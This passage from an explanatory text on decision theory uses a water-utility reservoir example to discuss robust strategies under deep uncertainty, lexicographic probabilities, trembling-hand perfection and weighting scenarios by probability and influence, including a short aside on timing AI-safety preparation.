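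Lempert and Collins compared three such approaches. One trades some optimal performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, another aims for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the last keeps options open. All three identified similar strategies as the most robust. McPhail and colleagues reported a broader agreement, which included optimal and precautionary methods.

For the approach based on acceptable results, Lempert and Collins accepted a regret of up to 12. In the course exercise, the optimal strategy exceeds this limit only when the threshold is below 0.6, and the cautious strategy never does. The limit was arbitrary, though, and if it were 7, the cautious strategy would exceed it at a threshold of 0.9.

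Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and the choice of policies is rich enough. The choice of policies matters because villagers with only the two strategies in the table must either risk the lake or give up about half of what they could gain at the high threshold. With more strategies available, they may find one that avoids the disaster while giving up less, much as the water board does with the altered reservoir.

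Two later studies apply the idea. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, used a model of climate policy and defined robustness as accepting a small decrease in expected performance for a significant improvement in the worst cases. The mixed programme fits this definition because it gives up 1.5 points of expected value and raises the worst payoff from 20 to 60. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response* returned to a lake problem and found that the performance of the strategy with the highest expected utility deteriorated severely under deep uncertainty. Both studies are about systems with a threshold, where a policy can fail suddenly and badly, so they are much weaker evidence about a choice like the utility's, where the reservoir's payoffs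 fall short without disaster.

How much protection planners should want also depends on their goal. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares decisions that treat estimated probabilities as exact with decisions that guard against a set of other probabilities around the estimate. It simulates both for every combination of true probabilities on a grid. Trusting the estimate gives the best average result if all the combinations count equally. Guarding against a small set, of size 0.1 on the study's scale, gives the lowest maximum regret, and trusting the estimate comes second. Making the worst result as good as possible requires a larger set, of size 0.36. The water board therefore can't decide from data alone how far to protect itself against an error in its 80% figure.

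### Breaking ties with very small probabilities

For some choices, even a probability close to zero is enough to change the plan. Suppose the utility can buy either of two pumps for its reservoir at the same price. Both work equally well under steady growth, but only one still works when the water is very low. The break-even probability of a drought is therefore zero, so any chance of a drought is enough to favor the pump that works in low water.

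A board that treated a drought as impossible would see no difference between the pumps, because standard expected value theory gives no weight to events of zero probability. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, call this a failure of *admissibility*, the requirement that nobody should choose a dominated option. Giving every event some positive probability would satisfy the requirement, but they find this too restrictive. In many games, each player is certain in equilibrium of what the other will do, yet may not want to ignore the alternatives completely.

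One proposal uses a ranked list of probability distributions instead of a single one. A decision-maker compares the options' expected payoffs under the first distribution and uses each later distribution only to break any remaining tie. The order is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Their example is a bet on a die. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6. The second covers the possibility that the die lands on an edge, and gives each of the twelve edges a probability of 1/12. One bet pays $1 if the die shows a one. Another pays $1 if it shows a two or lands on any edge. The bets have the same expected payoff on the faces, so the second is better because it also pays on edges. But if the payment on a one rises to $1.01, the first bet is better, even if the other paid a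 million dollars on an edge. In this system an edge is infinitely less likely than a face, so payoffs on edges matter only when the bets tie exactly on the faces.

The ranked list also helps with contingency plans. If the board gives a drought zero probability, standard theory treats all its options in a drought as equally good, which leaves no basis for choosing among them. If a further distribution on the list gives droughts some probability, the board can still compare its options.

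Planners who would use unlikely futures only to break ties are choosing as if those futures were infinitely unlikely, though most of them probably don't believe that. Under this rule, the water board would pick the original reservoir because it scores 10 points higher than the mixed programme under steady growth, however badly the reservoir performed in a drought. That can't be right when the board considers a drought 15% likely.

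Game theorists use the same idea to rule out some equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own move. In this example, two players each choose A or B without knowing the other's choice. The table gives both players' payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

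Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, because each would lose by switching. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would still get 0. But suppose there is a small probability *e* that the other player chooses A by mistake. Choosing A then has an expected payoff of *e*, while choosing B still has a payoff of 0, so A is better however small *e* is.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced such a test in 1975, now known as *trembling-hand perfection* because it allows for a player's hand to slip. The test gives every possible mistake a small chance of happening. An equilibrium passes if, for at least one pattern of these chances, every player's move remains a best reply as the chances shrink towards zero. In the example, the equilibrium where both players choose A passes, but the one where both choose B fails. In a companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities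 and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), Blume and his co-authors show that lexicographic beliefs characterise Selten's concept. A player in the example first assumes that the other will choose B, finds that A and B are equally good replies, and then considers that the other might choose A.

A slight change in the payoffs removes the effect. Suppose both players get 0.01 when both choose B. Choosing A is now better only if the chance of a mistake is above 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. If mistakes are rarer than that, the players have no reason to leave B, although both would get a hundred times more if they both chose A. So a very unlikely event can change which of two plans is better only if the plans are otherwise almost equal, or if one does enormously better when the event occurs.

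### Probability and influence

A scenario's weight in a choice between two plans is its probability multiplied by the difference the choice makes in that scenario. In the choice between the original reservoir and the mixed programme, steady growth has a weight of 8 (0.80 × 10), a drought 4.5 (0.15 × 30) and a collapse 2 (0.05 × 40). Steady growth is sixteen times as likely as a collapse but has only four times the weight, because the board's choice makes only a quarter as much difference under growth.

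A severe future doesn't necessarily affect which plan to choose. If an earthquake would destroy whatever the utility built, and the town would lose 500 points under every plan being compared, the choice between them would be the same however likely the earthquake was. The earthquake might be a strong reason to consider another plan, such as stronger pipes, but only because that plan would change the result.

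Other people's actions also affect the calculation. Suppose the regional government would send water in any drought, and this would help a town with a reservoir more than one with the mixed programme, reducing the difference between the plans from 30 points to 15. A drought would be as likely as before, but the board's choice would matter less if one came. The break-even probability of steady growth would therefore fall from 76.5% to 68%, giving the reservoir a much safer lead.

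Influence may also explain an odd result about the lake. According to *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques to provide an early warning signal for an approaching tipping point*, earlier studies found that caution does not always increase with uncertainty. As people become less sure where the threshold is, they may at first cut pollution. If they become even less sure, they may go back to polluting heavily because they can't tell whether a cut would do much to keep the lake below the threshold. They may do this even if they still think the lake is quite likely to turn cloudy.

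Some people who work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence think its early arrival deserves more weight in planning than its probability alone would give it, because fewer people would have time to act and each would make more difference. They add that preparing for an early arrival takes little away from preparing for a late one, since much of the work for a late arrival can be done after the more urgent work. On this view, even a 30% chance of arrival within four years could be enough to make preparing for it a top priority. But some preparations for a late arrival, such as training people or negotiating international agreements, take many years and may have to start now. The argument also depends heavily on how much more influence people would have in the early case. If effort achieves twice as much there, it is better spent on early arrival only when the probability of early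 arrival is above one in three. That threshold falls to one in five if effort achieves four times as much, and rises to one in two if it achieves no more. A 30% estimate could therefore lie on either side of the threshold, and estimates of influence are as uncertain as estimates of probability.

The water board has a smaller version of this problem, because its payoffs are also estimates. If the mixed programme would yield 60 in a drought instead of 70, the break-even probability of steady growth falls from 76.5% to 71%. If it would yield 80, the break-even probability rises to 80%, which is the board's estimate, so the two plans tie. If a drought would also empty the neighbouring network's reservoirs, reducing the mixed programme's yield to 40, the break-even probability falls to 50%. The board would probably learn more by asking its neighbour about water levels in past droughts than by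 trying to decide whether steady growth is 76% or 80% likely.
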